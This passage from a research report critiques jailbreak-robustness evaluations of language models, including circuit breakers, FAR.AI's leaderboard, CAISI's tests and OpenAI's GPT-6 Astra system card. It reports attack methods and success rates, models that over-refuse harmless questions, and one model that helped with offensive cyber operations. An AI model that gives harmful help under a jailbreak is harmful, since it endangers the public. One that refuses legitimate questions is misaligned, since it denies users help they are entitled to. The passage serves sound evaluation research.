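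### Stronger attacks on circuit breakers

Some of the original ASRs may also be too low because the attacks were weak. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) made a few simple changes to the attack that alters a model's embeddings and succeeded on 100% of requests, whereas the original paper had reported 15.7% on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama-3. Schwinn also helped develop CAT, a competing defence, but others can easily check a successful attack.

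This removes one of the three results in the earlier table that extra refusal could not explain. The change has limited practical importance for hosted models, because the embedding attack needs a form of direct access to the model's inputs that companies don't offer. Zou and colleagues call the attack unrealistically strong. But attackers can use it on open-weight models, and the original figures overstated the protection there. The result for prefilled answers does not depend on the embedding attack and remains the best evidence that circuit breakers did more than make the models cautious.

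### Designing a matched comparison

The obvious control for a matched test of R2D2 is a model trained from the same base on the same harmless conversations, but without the attacks. This would be a better control than Zephyr, which had additional training. A tester could adjust a system prompt until the control refused as many harmless commands as R2D2 does, then run PAIR and GCG against both models from scratch. If R2D2 still had the lower ASR, its extra refusals would not fully explain the difference. The GCG test should also include harmless requests with optimised strings attached, to check whether R2D2's advantage comes from reacting to the string.

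Circuit-breaker training has a setting for its overall strength, so a tester could train several versions at different strengths and plot their ASR against refusals on OR-Bench. Testing the original model with increasingly strict safety prompts would give a second curve. It would be strong evidence for circuit breakers if their curve were lower at every refusal rate, including rates near the original 4%. If the two curves met for PAIR but the circuit-breaker curve stayed lower for prefilled answers, the method would be useful mainly against attacks that bypass refusal.

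XSTest would be a poor source of benign prompts for evaluating circuit breakers because the models were trained on it. Any later study that ranks the released models by their XSTest refusals therefore favours them. The judge should count incoherent answers as refusals, since they help a user with a harmless question no more than a refusal does.

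## Comparing current commercial models

Most of the studies so far tested open models or defences that the testers could adjust. Outsiders who test a commercial system cannot adjust its refusal threshold. They can write a system prompt and sometimes choose how long the model reasons, but the developer controls the rest, including any filters that screen prompts and answers.

Developers can also change a system without changing its name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, includes scores for older models that may differ from those published when the models launched, because OpenAI may have tested later versions. A tester who measures attack success one month and benign refusals the next could therefore be measuring two different systems.

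OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company can make GPT-6 Astra refuse more for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI may well flag a team that sends thousands of harmful requests from one account. The team would then face a stricter model than a new attacker would, and the refusal rate on harmless questions from that account would overstate how often ordinary users see a refusal. Sending the same harmless questions from both the attacking account and a new one would show how large the difference is.

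### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

Timm and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared four flagship models: Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI. They tested Gemini in the week of 29 June 2026 and the other three in the week of 13 July.

They built their jailbreaks from 67 known techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. Each jailbreak used one technique to deliver the request and could add others, which gave more than 100 million possible combinations. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer specified 500 more. They left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, so the results cover only prompts fixed in advance.

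The 360 harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. Each of the five domains had 36 technical requests, where the harm lay in the information itself, and 36 that stated a harmful aim openly. A jailbreak first faced eight requests in a domain. If it succeeded on at least half, it faced 24 more, and if it again succeeded on half, it faced all 72. Timm and colleagues called it universal for that model and domain if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72. (Anthropic's first bounty set a stricter standard, detailed answers to all ten of its questions.)

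The table counts the jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Random search, of 1,000 | Expert's choice, of 500 | Average cost, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The order is unlikely to be due to chance. If we treat the random jailbreaks as independent, the 95% intervals are 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini. The expert's jailbreaks also exposed the same weak points as the random ones, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two sets of success rates across the ten pairings of Grok or Gemini with a domain. Separate security scores from F5 Labs (2026) also place an Anthropic model far above a Grok model, ranging in July from 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16.25 for Grok 4.3.

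### Does the ranking survive adjustment?

A model that already answers most harmful requests needs little help to pass 75%, so the counts could partly reflect baseline compliance. In Timm and colleagues' baseline test, which allowed ten attempts per request, Grok answered 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 one each, and Fable 5 none. All 17 answers were to technical requests that did not state a harmful aim.

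Grok's highest baseline was on radiological and nuclear weapons, where it answered 7 of the 72 requests without a jailbreak. To count as universal, a jailbreak in that domain had to succeed on at least 54 requests, so at least 47 of its successes were on requests that Grok had refused ten times. Abbott's formula lowers a 75% ASR in that domain only to 72%. Even this correction is probably too large, since the plain requests had ten attempts each and the jailbreaks apparently had one.

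FAR.AI's more detailed estimate of the cost to jailbreak Grok is lowest for chemistry, at $102, even though Grok answered no plain chemistry requests. The estimate for radiological and nuclear weapons is $136. If baseline compliance explained the results, Grok should have been easiest to jailbreak in the domain where it answered the most plain requests.

The ranking therefore survives adjustment, but with nearly all the baselines at zero there was very little to adjust.

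Timm and colleagues also asked each model to label every request as harmful or safe. The models labelled every request harmful, except for one explosives request that Grok labelled safe. Timm and colleagues infer that their attacks mostly test whether safeguards keep refusing, not whether the models recognize harm. Grok's results support this, because it answered seven radiological and nuclear requests that it also labelled harmful. But the team gave the models no harmless requests to label, so they measured a hit rate without a false-alarm rate. They also counted blocked or refused labelling attempts as "harmful" ratings, so a system that blocked every prompt would have scored 100%.

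### Requests that filters blocked

The table shows how often filters blocked the plain requests, averaged over the two kinds of request. The costs are FAR.AI's estimates for an attacker who screens random jailbreaks. "None" means random search found no universal jailbreak, which was the result in every domain for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

| Domain | Fable 5 blocked | GPT-5.6 blocked | Gemini blocked | Gemini cost | Grok blocked | Grok cost |
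|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | none | 82% | none |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

Filters blocked more than 80% of the plain requests in nine of the 20 combinations of model and domain. Random search broke none of these nine combinations but eight of the other eleven. Heavy filtering of harmful requests evidently goes with resistance to these attacks. Good filters and filters that block nearly anything on the topic would both produce this pattern.

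Fable 5 is the extreme case because its filter rejected every plain request. The baseline test therefore never reached the model behind the filter and doesn't measure how readily that model itself refuses. Anthropic has published low refusal rates on ordinary traffic for its Constitutional Classifiers, but those tests covered earlier systems and did not include cyberattacks.

GPT-5.6's resistance must have another source in three of the domains. In chemistry, its filter blocked about as few plain requests as Gemini's, and both systems had a baseline of zero, yet only Gemini was jailbroken. The GPT-5.6 model itself may have refused more firmly, or a filter may have caught the jailbroken prompts or the answers to them. These figures can't show which explanation is right, or how GPT-5.6 would respond to a chemistry student.

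Errors by the judges may also partly explain the absence of universal jailbreaks in biology. When Timm and colleagues compared their automated judges with human labels, the judges missed 33% of the real successes in biology, the highest rate of any domain. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would be expected to score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The error rate can't be that high for every attack, since ten of the expert's jailbreaks did reach the threshold in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the judges' errors are a reason to doubt that biology safeguards are as uniformly strong as they appear in the table.

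### No harmless requests

Timm and colleagues did not measure benign refusal. They removed requests with a plausible innocent use, which makes the ASRs cleaner but leaves out the cases where a cautious system and a discriminating one would behave differently. Their results support a claim about absolute robustness, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 withstood fixed attacks that repeatedly broke Gemini and Grok, but they can't show that the first two are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

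FAR.AI has published a Minimal Standard, under which no readily discoverable jailbreak of the kinds it tested should reliably get harmful help from a model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. However, the standard does not limit refusals of harmless requests, so a supplier could pass the chemistry part by blocking all questions about chemistry.

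Adding the missing measurement of how often models refuse harmless requests would take few prompts compared with the several hundred thousand that FAR.AI ran. For each of the 72 requests in a domain, a tester could write a harmless one with similar vocabulary, then send it both on its own and inside some of the jailbreaks. The tester should run these tests in the same week as the attacks and record filter blocks separately from model refusals.

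Outsiders could compare the two models at equal refusal rates. They can't loosen Fable 5, but they can put an adjustable filter in front of Gemini and tighten it until the filtered model refuses as many harmless chemistry questions as Fable 5 does. If random search then found no universal jailbreak for the filtered Gemini, its developer could match Fable 5's resistance to these attacks at the same refusal rate. If the search did find one, Fable 5's safeguards would be stopping these attacks in a way that the extra filtering does not.

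### Attacker cost as a measure of robustness

FAR.AI measures robustness by the price of finding a universal jailbreak. Unlike an ASR, a price can still distinguish between systems that all eventually fail. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work with most of the leading developers, Davies reported breaking every frontier model, though the newer safeguards took much more effort. With unlimited effort, all of those models would have the same ASR.

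The headline costs are averages, the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Grok's $58 thus implies a total of about $3,700, and Gemini's $278 about $5,000. The domain costs in the table above come from a separate model of an attacker who needs only one jailbreak. This attacker tries candidates in random order, screens each on eight requests, tests the survivors on about 100 and stops at the first that proves universal. The expected cost is

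$$\text{cost} = \bar{c}\,\big[K_1 + \bar{s}\,(K - K_1)\big] \times \frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v} \times R.$$

$\bar{c}$ is the average price of a query, $K_1$ is 8, $K$ is 103 and $\bar{s}$ is the average chance that a candidate passes the screen. Multiplying $\bar{c}$ by the bracket gives the cost of testing one candidate. The fraction is the number of candidates the attacker expects to try, where $|V|$ is the size of the pool and $w_v$ is the chance that candidate $v$ passes both tests. The last factor, $R$, is at least 1 and raises the cost when the successful jailbreaks are variations on one idea.

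The dollar amounts are rough. For Grok and cyberattacks, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24, while the formula gives $206. Because the formula includes the price of a query, a developer would appear twice as secure if it doubled its prices. FAR.AI cautions that the figures assume an attacker with FAR.AI's tools, and that they measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for one.

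The lower bound for the two unbroken models is also doubtful. When random search found nothing, Timm and colleagues replaced $\sum_v w_v$ with about 3, the highest value consistent with that result at 95% confidence. The resulting bound is $14,200 both for an attacker who screens candidates and for one who runs the full test on all of them. By the formula, screening should cut the cost to about a thirteenth when nearly every candidate fails the first eight requests, so the bound for an attacker who screens should be near $1,100. That is still above every estimate for Gemini and Grok, so the ranking would not change, but the "hundredfold" gap in FAR.AI's summary may be much too large.

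None of this removes the effect of refusal propensity. Suppose that, in the threshold model, the attack shifts of an attacker's candidate jailbreaks are normally distributed with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1. A jailbreak reaches a 75% ASR if its shift is at least $D - t + 0.67$. The table shows how many candidates the attacker has to try on average.

| Model | Benign refusal rate | Baseline compliance | Candidates that reach 75% | Average number tried |
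|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 2.5 | 0.6% | 30.9% | 63% | 1.6 |
| A | 6.7% | 6.7% | 25% | 4 |
| B | 30.9% | 0.6% | 4.7% | 21 |
| C | 6.7% | 0.6% | 4.7% | 21 |

Model B costs about five times as much to break as Model A, only because it refuses more. Model C costs exactly as much to break as B, but it distinguishes harmful from harmless requests better and refuses far fewer harmless ones. Measuring the attacker's effort in hours instead of dollars would give the same result, since the hours also depend on how many candidates fail.

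The 75% threshold makes the measure especially likely to overrate crude filters. Suppose a filter picks 30% of the requests in a domain at random and blocks them however the attacker phrases them. No jailbreak can then succeed on more than 70%, so the price of a universal jailbreak is infinite, even though the filter can't recognise harm and the attacker still gets most of the answers. Reporting the cost of reaching several success rates, such as 25%, 50% and 75%, would expose such cases.

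FAR.AI varied the settings of its cost model, including the 75% bar, and the models' ranking stayed the same. These checks don't measure the models' general tendency to refuse, because the cost formula has no term for harmless requests.

### CAISI's evaluations

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI's summary doesn't include the models' response rates without the jailbreak, so readers can't tell how much of the 94% was due to it.

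For someone worried about misuse, the gap is alarming whatever the baseline was. Random refusals can't plausibly explain it, because DeepSeek's model would have had to refuse 91% of requests at random to bring its ASR down to 8%. A lower refusal threshold could explain it, but only if the American models also refused many more harmless requests. The two rates are 3.0 apart on the $z$ scale. If the models had equal discriminability and the jailbreak shifted them equally, and if R1-0528 refused 0.1% of some set of harmless requests, the American models would refuse about 45% of the same set. A test on borderline harmless questions could settle whether they do.

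The systems may not have been comparable either. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the companies' own services. CAISI could easily do this with the DeepSeek models and OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights are public, but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 are closed. If CAISI reached those two through their developers' services, it compared models running alone with systems that may have had added filters. The comparison would still be fair for an attacker choosing between them, but it would be weaker evidence of how the companies trained their models.

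CAISI's later evaluations of two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, concentrated on capability and gave no jailbreak results. In July 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but was potentially more robust to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models.

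Those two findings suggest that resistance to jailbreaks and readiness to block don't always go together. But they use different reference groups, so they don't show that GLM-5.2 resists attacks better than a model that blocks equally often. "Sensitive" is also ambiguous, so blocking fewer such questions is a weakness if they were dangerous but a strength if they came from legitimate biologists.

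Some models comply with harmful requests so readily that a jailbreak test is nearly pointless, because its ASR would mostly measure what they do without a jailbreak. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute jointly evaluated one such model, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it helped with exploit development and offensive cyber operations "without pushback".

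### GPT-6 Astra's system card

OpenAI reports tests of both jailbreak resistance and refusal of benign requests for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI plots how safely each model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones, including those on sensitive or easily misread topics. Astra improved on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both axes, and OpenAI says it is less likely to refuse harmless requests or fill its answers with caveats.

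OpenAI then attacked the models in two ways. One test used a fixed set of adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI had other models write these prompts specifically to break earlier GPT models, so the comparison is biased against them, and OpenAI acknowledges that their lower scores were to be expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of training, to check that Astra had not just learned its training attacks.

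The other test is more convincing. Attackers that OpenAI had also kept out of training held conversations with each model and adapted their strategy to its replies. With $n$ attempts allowed, a model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. Astra also did better than the earlier models on this test.

These results count against the idea that Astra resists jailbreaks only because it refuses more, since it also refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessors. They are the best evidence of this kind for a current commercial model, although they come from its developer. However, OpenAI does not describe any of its harmless requests as wrapped in a jailbreak, so it is unclear whether Astra refuses harmless requests that look like attacks. Training on a stream of attacks can teach a model to do this, as seems to have happened with R2D2.

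The other gap is that OpenAI ran its jailbreak and harmful-request tests without the classifiers that protect the public product. Those classifiers should stop more attacks, but they and the stricter treatment of flagged users can also block harmless requests. The published improvement in refusals may therefore differ from what customers see. Gray Swan, an outside company, did test how a version with safeguards handled instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated ASR was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that result but not how many legitimate tasks the protected version refused.
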